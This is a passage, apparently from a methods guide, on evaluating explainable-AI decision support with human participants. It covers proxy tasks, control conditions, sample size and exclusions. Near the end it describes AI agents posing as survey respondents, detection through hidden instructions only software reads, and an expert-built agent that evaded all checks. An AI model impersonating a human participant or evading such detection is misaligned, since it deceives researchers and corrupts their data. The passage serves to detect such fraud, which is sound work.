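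For the insurance company, suppose that 60% of claims are valid and every correct decision counts the same. Paying every claim gives a baseline of 0.60. Suppose the ideal reader could decide 85% of claims correctly from the files, and the clerks' decisions without explanations, once calibrated, score 0.80. The theoretic value is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, but the human-complementary value is only 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. An explanation that raises the clerks' accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 therefore achieves four fifths of the possible improvement, even though the gain is only 0.04.

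Calibration makes a difference when people decide very badly. If the clerks refused so many valid claims that they were right only 55% of the time, an ideal reader might do best to ignore their decisions and pay every claim, which would score 0.60. An explanation could then improve the clerks' accuracy by as much as 0.30, which is more than the theoretic value. But the company could get the first 0.05 of that by telling them that most claims are valid.

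The benchmark is difficult to estimate for texts and images. Every hotel review is different, so an ideal reader who had memorised which reviews in the data were fake would score 100% without learning anything general. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data they had set aside. Grouping discards details, however, so a person who reads the original text may notice something the ideal reader could not use. Guo and colleagues warn that the benchmark is then no longer a guaranteed upper limit.

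### What random heatmaps can do

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative.

All three kinds of explanation helped participants detect deceptive reviews. Heatmaps that highlighted the ten most important words raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13). Examples of similar reviews raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11). Heatmaps that highlighted ten random words raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

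The four kinds of explanation tested on each set of reviews, book and beer, changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Showing reasons for both possible answers made people slightly less accurate at judging the beer reviews (−0.03 to −0.01).

The two tasks differed greatly in how much explanations could improve decisions. Without explanations, people's judgments of deceptive reviews captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions had not already captured. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the lack of improvement. But they did the calculation after the results were known, so researchers still need to test the method by publishing a prediction before running a study.

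The prediction also assumes that an explanation helps only through the information it contains. Guo and colleagues stress elsewhere that an explanation with little information of its own may still help people use the information in the case itself. A low score for the explanation alone therefore doesn't rule out a benefit.

The random heatmaps in the reanalysis could not show why the AI had judged a review to be deceptive, so the gain of 0.07 must have another cause. The highlighting may have led people to follow the AI more often, which would raise accuracy if the AI was much better than people at this task, as in the experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. It may also have made people read more carefully.

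The real heatmaps improved on the random ones by only 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlap. Most of the 0.10 gain over no heatmaps may therefore have come from the presence of highlighting rather than the content of the explanation. If Lai and Tan had compared real heatmaps only with no heatmaps, readers would have attributed the whole gain to that content. Senoner and colleagues had no group with random heatmaps, so the same doubt applies to their results with radiologists.

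### Does an explanation have to let people verify the advice?

An explanation cannot help people who know nothing about the task, according to Chen and colleagues' framework, or an ideal reader who already extracts all the information in the case, according to Guo and colleagues' framework. It can help people in between, who know enough to judge what it shows them but would not have noticed it unaided.

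Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of people whom an explanation can help. Some perceive the case unclearly, and an explanation can make the important information easier to find. Others understand the case but decide carelessly or under time pressure, and an explanation can help them check the AI's answer. Like Chen and colleagues, they conclude that someone with no prior knowledge would need direct information about the correct answer, such as the probability that the advice is right.

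Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful without revealing the correct answer, because it can help people combine the AI's advice with other information. They reject Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the AI's answer, although that claim seems to follow from the point above.

Suppose a fifth of the insurer's claims come from hospital patients. The system gives correct advice on 40% of these and 90% of the rest. A clerk who follows all the advice is right 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4). Now the company tells clerks, in a note on each hospital claim, that the system gets 60% of such claims wrong. A clerk who reverses the advice on these claims is right 84% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6), without verifying any of them.

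Fok and Weld could reply that this note doesn't explain the advice. It gives information about z, which the company can get only by comparing the system's past advice with the correct answers. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information because an explanation computed from g alone doesn't contain it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as an explanation.

Whether verification is necessary also depends on the goal. It is clearly not necessary for helping people decide better than they would with unexplained advice, since even random heatmaps achieved that. But Fok and Weld were concerned with complementary performance. People who follow an AI more often, regardless of whether it is right, can at best match the AI's accuracy or their own, whichever is higher. To beat both, they have to follow right advice more readily than wrong advice. In Marusich and colleagues'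 experiment, people who saw only the predictions already did this to some extent. Persuasive explanations did not strengthen this tendency, and fewer of the people who received them were more accurate than the AI.

The experiments by Senoner and colleagues fit Fok and Weld's claim better. With heatmaps, 73% of the factory workers outperformed the AI. A worker can compare the marked spot with the picture of a faultless board and see whether a part is missing. A radiologist still has to decide whether a marked shadow is a lesion. The radiologists became no better at rejecting wrong advice. However, the two experiments also differed in difficulty and setting, and each included only five pieces of wrong advice.

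A better test would use the same boards throughout, include many more AI errors, and vary whether workers see the heatmap and whether they see the reference picture. If heatmaps work by letting workers verify the advice, they should help workers reject much more of the wrong advice with the reference picture than without it.

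## Which use case and control conditions should the study have?

The use case consists of the participants' task, the system that advises them and the situation they are in. Researchers often choose a use case because data for it are readily available. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Many of these experiments asked people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, because two datasets on the subject were popular.

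A written theory helps a team choose the use case and control conditions, because each effect it predicts can appear only in certain circumstances. For example, if the theory is that explanations help people catch wrong advice, the system has to make mistakes that participants sometimes miss on their own but can recognise once the explanation points to them.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) chose the maze task in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* this way. Their theory concerned the effort of checking, so they needed a task with adjustable difficulty that allowed several kinds of explanation. They also wanted more than two possible answers, because a person guessing blindly between two options will agree with wrong advice half the time, which looks like reliance on the AI. With the maze's four exits, this happens only a quarter of the time.

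For a real product, the team should first find out what its users would do with an explanation. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Adde and Strümke (2025) spent 18 months following the development of a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. The clinicians trusted the system when a simple graph let them compare its prediction with their own assessment, and they did not need details of its inner workings. Testing how well they understood the model would not have revealed this.

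### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish three levels of evaluation and argue that a paper's claim should match the level of its evaluation.

| Level | Who does what | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field do the real task, or part of it. | The explanation helps such users with this task. |
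| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task. | Explanations of this kind can have the predicted effect on people. |
| Functionally grounded | Researchers compute a score without participants. | The explanation has a certain formal property, which may or may not help anyone. |

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without people appropriate when earlier human studies have validated the type of model, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment would be unethical. Some researchers now use language models instead of participants in prediction tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation. If they do, a high score is not evidence that the explanation was useful.

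The insulin study was human-grounded because its participants were healthy and the choice of dose was simplified. Other human-grounded studies replace the decision with a proxy task such as forward simulation, but a person can do well at one task and badly at the other. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird recognition, points out that a person can identify a bird correctly and still fail to predict that the model will get it wrong.

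### A proxy task that misled

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a proxy task carry over to decisions. They used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong about six plates.

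The study used two types of explanation. One showed four other plates the AI identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Either type could reveal a mistake. For example, the ingredient list for one plate of apples and beets included avocados and bacon. Each person who received explanations saw one type for 12 plates and the other for the remaining 12.

In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw each photograph with the plate's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's answer alone, and 65 saw the answer with explanations.

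| | Proxy task, examples | Proxy task, ingredients | Decisions, examples | Decisions, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this type | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who did the proxy task trusted and preferred the examples, while people who made decisions trusted and preferred the ingredients. Overall accuracy on the proxy task was 64% for both types. But in the decision experiment, people were much better at overruling wrong advice when they had examples (p = 0.01). When the advice was right, they did about equally well with examples (78%) and ingredients (81%).

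The ratings were misleading even in the decision experiment, because people preferred the type of explanation with which they caught fewer errors. A team relying on either accuracy in the proxy task or the decision-makers' preferences would have missed the advantage of examples. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making decisions can skip it and follow the advice. Proxy participants found the ingredients more mentally demanding than the examples, which fits this account, but the decision experiment did not measure mental demand. In a further study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as the proxy participants had. Speaking may have made them pay closer attention, but the group was very small.

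The two experiments also differed in that only the proxy participants knew the true fat content, and they earned $2 instead of $5. The reversal shows that the two evaluations disagree, but because of these differences it doesn't show exactly why.

The evidence that explanations improved decisions at all is weaker. People were right 46% of the time without advice, 68% with unexplained advice and 74% with explained advice, while copying the AI every time would have scored 75%. The reported p-value for the difference between explained and unexplained advice is 0.02, but the test treated all 24 answers from a person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

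### A real task with real users

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer's model gives each card purchase a risk score, and analysts review those with intermediate scores, which they can approve, reject or pass to a senior colleague. The researchers assigned 500 past purchases to each of seven conditions.

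The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the purchase price, and a wrongly rejected purchase as a loss of 0.8 times the price.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
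| Data, score and real feature attributions (three methods) | 9.7 to 11.6% | 58 to 67 | 80.9 to 83.2% |
| Data, score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The real explanations did not significantly change the revenue lost, but they made the analysts slower (p = 0.03 for the three methods combined) and more confident. The analysts went through the conditions in order, starting with the data alone and ending with the random and irrelevant features. Practice could therefore account for some of the speed gained with the score, but not for the slowdown when explanations were added later.

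The table also shows why the measure has to fit the task. As with the circuit boards, approving everything leads to high plain accuracy. An analyst who did so would have been right 85% of the time, more often than participants in any condition, but would have lost about 13% of the revenue if all purchases had cost the same.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with the same analysts, whose results were more favourable to explanations. Explanations seemed to restore much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. But half of the purchases were fraudulent, the analysts could not pass on doubtful cases, and the measure was plain accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different results to such choices. This is plausible, but they changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

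### What can a team safely simplify?

The fraud study also shows the drawbacks of a realistic use case. With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign different people to different conditions. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, enough to rule out a large improvement in catching fraud but not a small one. With a simple task, researchers can recruit hundreds of people, know every correct answer and decide exactly where the system errs. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that a less realistic use case can make an evaluation more valid, because it gives the researchers more control.

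The food experiments are compatible with this. Their decision task was also simple, and lay people completed it with a simulated AI in online sessions of about ten minutes. The proxy task used the same photographs but changed what people did with the explanations. A team studying decisions can therefore simplify the material, but participants should still make a decision and be free to ignore the explanation.

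Other purposes call for other tasks. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, distinguish six usage contexts: improving a model, assessing what a system can do, supporting decisions, adjusting a system's behaviour, learning about a subject and auditing a model. They asked 35 XAI experts and 32 people with financial investments to rate how much 12 qualities of an explanation matter in these contexts, from 1 to 5. (The investors did not rate model improvement.)

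Completeness, meaning that an explanation covers everything the AI uses or applies to many of its outputs, was rated 4.28 on average for auditing but only 3.34 for decision support. For decision support, showing the AI's certainty was rated highest (4.31). Explanations that apply to new cases score better in forward simulation, so it suits a study of auditing better than one of decision support. For decision support, Liao and colleagues suggest testing whether people can tell from the explanation that a prediction is uncertain. Their ratings are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting what will help, because they are opinions about imagined situations, and the food experiments give reason not to trust such opinions too far.

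### Settings of the task

Once the team has chosen a task, it still has to specify several settings, some of which can determine whether any effect appears.

**Stakes.** In one of the maze experiments, 114 people each earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They followed wrong advice less often when the bonus was higher. A study without a bonus may therefore overestimate how often people follow wrong advice when mistakes have serious consequences.

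**Difficulty.** In the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced how often people followed wrong advice in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but had no detectable effect in mazes of 25 by 25 or 10 by 10. A study with only the smaller mazes would have missed the benefit. Before the study, the team had six people solve the mazes without AI and dropped any medium or hard maze that all six solved. A very easy task can still show which explanations people prefer. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a survey that used photographs of familiar animals, such as elephants and zebras, so that all 148 respondents could judge which explanations were best. Such a task leaves almost no room for explanations to improve anyone's recognition of the animals.

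**The system's accuracy.** Persuading people to follow the AI will look more helpful the more accurate the AI is, as the insurance example showed. Vasconcelos and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. An AI that makes more errors provides more data on how people respond to wrong advice, but it may also make them more suspicious than they would be of the real system.

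Participants need to see the AI's advice in a study of persuasion, but not in a test of whether they can predict it. The timing of the advice also matters. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A team that adopts this procedure will measure the combined effect of the procedure and the explanation.

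People who get feedback on whether each decision was correct can discover the system's weaknesses without any explanation. In the maze experiments, participants got feedback only during training, so that their view of the AI would not keep changing during the measurement. But if the theory is that good results build trust, feedback has to continue during the measurement.

The length of the learning phase affects what the study measures. Pilot participants in the maze study behaved erratically until they were used to the AI. A short phase measures first impressions, which may favour explanations that take little time to understand, while a long one can show that people stop reading the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their analysts gradually got better at ignoring the explanations.

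**Real or hand-made explanations.** Hand-made explanations let researchers test whether a kind of explanation would help if a method could produce it. In the mazes, the explanation was the AI's proposed path, and wrong paths always went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could see the error. Few real XAI methods make errors that visible. A study that makes claims about a particular method needs to use the explanations that method generates, including the bad ones.

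Online studies reach more people, but van der Waa and colleagues recommend a controlled room where possible, because the quality of online data is uncertain. However, people may read explanations more carefully when a researcher is watching, which is a drawback of laboratory studies if the theory concerns effort.

### Control conditions

The theory also determines what the explained advice should be compared with. Each control condition deals with a different rival account of a good result:

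| Control condition | What the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|
| Person alone | People would have done as well without the system. |
| Advice without explanation | The advice alone produced the improvement. |
| Advice with a random or uninformative explanation | Extra material on the screen, or the mere presence of a reason, produced the improvement. |

The most common mistake is to compare explained advice only with no advice. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a study that did this. Its five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen better with an explained AI warning than without any AI, but the explanation may have contributed nothing. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses language models in place of human participants, makes the same comparison and acknowledges that it measures the combined effect of advice and explanation.

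Giving advice without an explanation closes that gap, but an explanation may make people more careful whatever it contains, as the random heatmaps on hotel reviews suggested. A random explanation of the same length and appearance controls for this, but it is not perfectly neutral. The fraud analysts rated the quality of their information lower with random or irrelevant features than with no explanation, although they had the same data. If a random explanation makes people distrust the advice, the real one will look better by comparison. The study therefore needs both controls, so that the team can check whether the random explanation itself has an effect.

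Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend explanations written by people as another baseline. If these don't help either, the problem may be the task rather than the XAI method.

Every extra condition requires more participants. When the claim is about the explanation, the first condition to drop is the one where people work without the AI, because a small pilot can show roughly how well they do.

### A worked choice for the insurance clerk

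According to Theory A, the stated reasons show clerks that the system wrongly applies its 90-day limit to hospital patients, so the clerks catch more of its errors. According to Theory B, any reason makes the advice more convincing. The insurer wants to know which is right before it pays for a trial in its offices.

A simplified task with hand-made reasons is enough for this, provided that participants know the hospital rule and make real decisions. Each decides 60 claims with the advice on the screen:

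- 12 late claims from hospital patients, which the system wrongly refuses
- 12 late claims from other people, which it rightly refuses
- 12 hospital claims within the limit, with correct advice
- 24 other claims, with correct advice

The advice is right 80% of the time. Overruling every refusal for lateness corrects all 12 errors but introduces 12 new ones, as does overruling the advice on every hospital claim. People can catch the errors without rejecting good advice only if they consider both whether the refusal was for lateness and whether the claim is a hospital claim.

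Each file contains the dates and the hospital stay, but finding them takes some effort. Participants first practise on 20 other claims with feedback. They then decide the 60 test claims without feedback and earn a bonus for each correct decision. A pilot has to confirm that participants who see no reasons catch some of the errors but not most. It should also check that the practice is too short for most of these participants to discover the hospital problem.

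One group sees only the advice. Another sees the true reason, such as "Refuse, because the receipt is more than 90 days old." A third sees an equally long reason that is true of the claim but played no part in the advice, such as "Refuse, because the claim is for a household item." The accounts then predict different shares of wrong advice caught (the figures are invented, as before):

| | Advice only | Irrelevant reason | True reason |
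|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A: people learn about the limit | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Theory B: any reason persuades | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Extra text makes people more careful | 30% | 40% | 40% |

Without the group that gets irrelevant reasons, the team could conclude that participants understood more when they were only more careful, since either would raise the share of errors caught. If the team also wants participants to predict the system's advice for new claims, it should put that test at the end. People who expect to predict the advice will study the reasons more closely, and their decisions will no longer show what clerks do when they are free to ignore the reasons.

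If Theory A passes, the insurer can move to an application-grounded study with its own clerks, past claims in their usual proportions, and the reasons its actual system generates. That study should measure the money lost through wrong decisions and the time spent on each claim, because reasons that help clerks catch a few more errors may still cost more than they save.

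## Who should take part, and how many people are needed?

A theory of expected effects is about people with certain knowledge, goals and habits, so a study can test it only on such people. In the insurance example, Theory A depends on clerks knowing that hospital patients have more time to claim, so the team cannot test it on people who don't know that rule, however carefully they read the reasons. Theory B, that any stated reason persuades, assumes no special knowledge, so the team could test it on almost anyone.

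| Group | What they bring | A theory the insurer could test on them |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | Ordinary reading habits | Any reason makes people accept more advice. |
| Domain experts (the clerks) | Knowledge of the task, routines, time pressure | The reasons help clerks recognise wrong refusals. |
| AI developers | Knowledge of how models work and fail | The reasons help developers find the faulty 90-day rule. |
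| People affected (the claimants) | Facts about their own case, a stake in the result | The reasons help claimants judge whether to appeal. |

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 XAI user studies from 2012 to mid-2022. Of these, 152 addressed only lay people, 23 only technical experts and 14 only domain experts. Their review has no separate category for people affected by a decision, although they note that many ethical frameworks demand explanations so that people can object. Claimants also need different measures from clerks, because claimants' satisfaction with a reason would partly reflect whether the insurer had paid the claim.

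### Does background change the effect of an explanation?

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed three robots to people with and without a background in AI. The robots took the same steps to bring food to stranded space explorers. One gave reasons in plain language, one only described its actions, and one displayed the numbers behind its choices. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, and the people with an AI background were more prone to it. The study measured perceptions, such as how intelligent a robot seemed, so it doesn't show who would have relied on a faulty robot. It is still a good reason for developers not to test explanations on their colleagues.

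*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Zöller et al., 2025) reports a study in which 36 people of varied expertise used a system that builds machine-learning models automatically. Only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better.

Knowledge of the task may matter too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants stated for each problem whether they could solve it themselves. They were most accurate with the AI's solution alone on problems they said they could solve, but did much better with explanations on the others. This may not contradict the theorem by Chen and colleagues that explanations cannot help people who know nothing about the task, because someone who can't solve a problem may still spot a bad step in a solution. The problems people said they could not solve were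 probably also harder, which may explain some of the difference.

Much of the other evidence consists of ratings. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated the explanations more favourably than experts did, but the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.082). The paper concludes that novices benefit from simple visual explanations and experts need depth, but experts may rate everything more harshly. To show that background changes the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare people who receive it with people who don't, among both novices and experts.

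In the study by Truss and colleagues, frequent users of XAI tools gained less understanding from the added text than others did, but people who often used AI in everyday life gained somewhat more trust from it. A single question about "experience with AI" would have mixed these two groups.

### Writing and checking inclusion criteria

An inclusion criterion should name the knowledge or habit that the theory depends on. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI, and a person can have any one of these without the others. For Theory A, "decides claims from hospital patients correctly without advice" is a better criterion than "experienced clerk", which could include someone who handles only car insurance and has never used the hospital rule. The team can check this with a few practice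 claims, and lay people who have learned the rule can also qualify.

The check should come before the team assigns people to conditions, and it should hide what the team is looking for. Paid participants have a reason to answer yes to "Do you work in insurance?", so it is safer to have them pick their occupation from a list.

The team also has to decide in advance what to do with people who fail the check. The insulin researchers kept 17 such volunteers and had to justify this afterwards. Strict criteria make participants more alike and an effect easier to detect, but the conclusion then applies to fewer people.

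### How many people does a comparison need?

Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive and aim for 80% power, so they would miss one in five real effects of that size. For two equal groups, these conventions give a simple rule:

people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

The variable d is the difference, measured in standard deviations. Halving d quadruples the number of people needed. The last column of the table is for equivalence tests, explained below.

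| Difference (d) | People per group to detect it | People per group to rule it out if the true difference is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 | 18 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 64 | 70 |
| 0.2 (small) | 393 | about 430 |
| 0.09 (Haag's estimate for explanations) | about 1,940 | about 2,110 |

With three or more groups, researchers often use the effect size f, which is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of scores within groups. Three groups of 15, as in each insulin experiment, have 80% power only if f is at least about 0.48. At that value, group membership accounts for f² / (1 + f²), or 19%, of the variance. If the middle group lies halfway between the others, the best and worst groups have to be almost 1.2 within-group standard deviations apart. In the insulin study, group membership accounted for 8% of the variance in task performance, far less than the study could reliably detect.

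Testing whether an explanation affects two kinds of people differently takes many more participants than testing whether it helps one kind. Suppose an explanation raises novices' scores by half a standard deviation and does nothing for experts. Detecting the gain in a study of novices alone takes 128 people. Detecting the difference between novices and experts takes about 126 people in each of four groups (novices and experts, with and without the explanation), or roughly 500 in all. Few of the studies comparing experts and novices have close to that many participants.

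A within-subjects design needs fewer participants. If people's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, 34 people are enough to detect a medium effect. Collecting more decisions from each person also helps, but only up to a point. The three fraud analysts in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues made thousands of decisions, but the results still describe only those three people.

For the insurance study, assume the share of errors caught has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across participants. The 20-point gain under Theory A is then 0.8 standard deviations, and 26 people per group would be enough to detect it. Detecting the 10-point loss under Theory B takes about 100 per group. The team had also promised to drop Theory A's arrow if the 95% confidence interval for the gain lay entirely below 10 points. If the true gain is zero, an 80% chance of that result also requires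 about 100 people per group. The study therefore needs about 300 people across its three groups. If each person saw 24 errors instead of 12, the team would still need nearly 90 per group, because most of the variation comes from differences between people.

### What a non-significant result shows

If an explanation improves scores by half a standard deviation, a study with two groups of 15 people has a 26% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. Even if both groups had the same average score, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.75 to +0.75 standard deviations, so the study could not rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

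Small studies also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. With 15 people per group, an observed difference has to be at least 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction will be at least nearly four times too large. A researcher who uses such a published effect to plan the next study will recruit far too few people.

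To claim that an explanation makes no meaningful difference, a team needs an equivalence test. The team first states the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.5 standard deviations. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to show that the true difference is above −0.5 and the other that it is below +0.5. If both are significant at the 5% level, the team can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. With 15 people per group, the interval would extend 0.62 standard deviations in each direction even if the group averages were identical, so the test could not show equivalence.

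Baer and colleagues planned a one-sided equivalence test and used it to rule out a ten-point drop in accuracy. Truss and colleagues found no significant difference in how well their texts worked for explanations of different scope, but they did not run an equivalence test. They rightly say that this result doesn't show the texts work equally well for every scope.

### How XAI researchers choose and generalise from samples

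Peters and Carman found that 194 of the 220 studies they reviewed (88%) gave no reason for the number of participants, even though they accepted almost any reason, including a limited budget or the size of earlier studies. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. None of the 27 qualitative studies justified its sample, though qualitative researchers can do so without a power analysis, for example by interviewing people until further interviews add no new ideas. Describing the work as preliminary or exploratory would have been a fair excuse, but only 11 of the 220 papers did so.

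In 150 papers, at least one conclusion went beyond the people studied, for example by stating in the present tense what "users" prefer. Of these, 127 did not justify their sample size. Among the 152 studies of lay people, 107 showed no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background, and 84 of those 107 still drew broad conclusions.

The count of broad conclusions depends on wording, because one unqualified sentence was enough for a paper to be included, even if it stated its limits elsewhere. The missing justifications and background checks are more serious, because a reader cannot make up for them by reading carefully.

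Peters and Carman also argue that broader conclusions were not associated with larger samples. They found a correlation of 0.17 (p = 0.061), with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.34. That interval is too wide to rule out a link, and the correlation became significant (p = 0.027) when they left out 14 papers that had not been peer reviewed. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it does not make the estimate apply to other people. For example, a study of a thousand online workers who know nothing about insurance cannot show how insurance clerks use explanations.

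They recommend that authors justify their sample size, report participants' relevant background and state who the results apply to. Rong and colleagues add that a paper should report how many people were in each condition and how the researchers recruited and paid them.

### Careless participants online

Researchers who recruit online cannot see whether participants are paying attention, so they usually include an attention check, such as an item that tells people to select "disagree". They can also set a minimum completion time and check whether people did the task at all.

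Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, show how many people such checks can remove. They recruited 76 people to edit ten AI-written summaries. Sixty came from the platform Prolific and received $6 for a task of about 30 minutes, while the others were students who received course credit. Of the 64 who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left 30. At this rate, the insurer would have to recruit 760 people to keep 300.

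The exclusions affected one condition more than the others, possibly because its pages loaded more slowly. After uneven exclusions, the remaining groups may differ in diligence, and random assignment no longer ensures that they are comparable. Gröner and Chiou also report results with milder exclusions and say that their conclusions hold.

XAI studies are especially vulnerable to this problem. Reading an explanation takes time, so a minimum time per decision would remove more people from the group without explanations. Removing everyone who ignored the explanations would exclude the people whose behaviour the effort account of overreliance is meant to explain. It is safer to exclude people based on what they do in a practice phase that is the same for everyone and comes before random assignment. A bonus for correct decisions can also help because it gives people a reason to read, whereas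 a flat fee rewards speed.

### Language models that answer in people's place

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed surveys coherently and passed attention checks. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that he confuses people who get help from a language model with agents that sign up and answer on their own when he warns of an "existential threat". Using such agents is much harder on platforms that verify identities and track accounts over time. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

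Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) have since measured the problem in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people they met in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but very few people. The ordinary attention check was not one of the five. The tests they kept detect unnaturally fast or uniform typing, abilities that no human has, obedience to instructions in transparent text that only software can read, and suspicious browser behaviour.

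Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. The rate was 6.0% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41.0% among workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Some of those who failed may have pasted in their answers. The rate on Prolific did not differ significantly from the rate in person, but with about 200 people in each sample, the true rate on Prolific could still be about seven points higher.

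Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests. It was never caught, but each survey took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, and paid only $1. Fraud with such an agent would currently lose money. The cost will probably fall, so researchers should change their tests regularly.

People who get help from a language model are harder to detect, and the five tests may miss them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. They may not all have used a language model, but the figure is high enough to concern researchers who ask participants to describe in writing how an AI system works.

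Tasks that record behaviour are also vulnerable to computer-generated responses. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) found several sets of reaction times that looked computer-generated among those of 39 Prolific participants. In a forward simulation test, a participant could paste the case and the explanation into a chatbot, and the score would then measure the chatbot's understanding. A study like the insurer's would benefit from using a platform with a low failure rate in a recent audit, recording typing and pasting, and testing part of the sample in person for comparison.

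### Can simulated participants replace people?

Some researchers use language models as participants on purpose, because the models are cheap and always available. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated an XAI study by Celar and Byrne with seven language models. The original participants saw an app's judgments about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe. They rated how helpful causal or counterfactual explanations were, then predicted the app's output for new cases and stated their confidence.

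The two best models reproduced six of the original study's nine statistical conclusions. They did best on predictions and worst on confidence. A smaller version of one model matched people better than its larger version, and the results also depended on whether the model could see its earlier answers. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues could identify the best models only because they already had the human results, which a team with a new explanation would not have. The researchers also acknowledge that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

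*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews larger tests. In one, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. This is a serious problem for XAI, where many real effects are close to zero.

One reason may be that simulated answers vary too little. If the share of errors caught has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points among people but only 10 among simulated participants, a difference of 5 points will look like a medium effect instead of a small one. With many simulated participants, the difference will also be statistically significant.

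Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, lists six fallacies behind the idea of replacing people:

- Token prediction as human intelligence: equating a system that predicts text with a mind shaped by a body and a social life.
- The average human: assuming that a model answers as a typical person would.
- Alignment as explanation: concluding from similar answers that similar processes produced them.
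- Anthropomorphism: crediting a model with beliefs and intentions.
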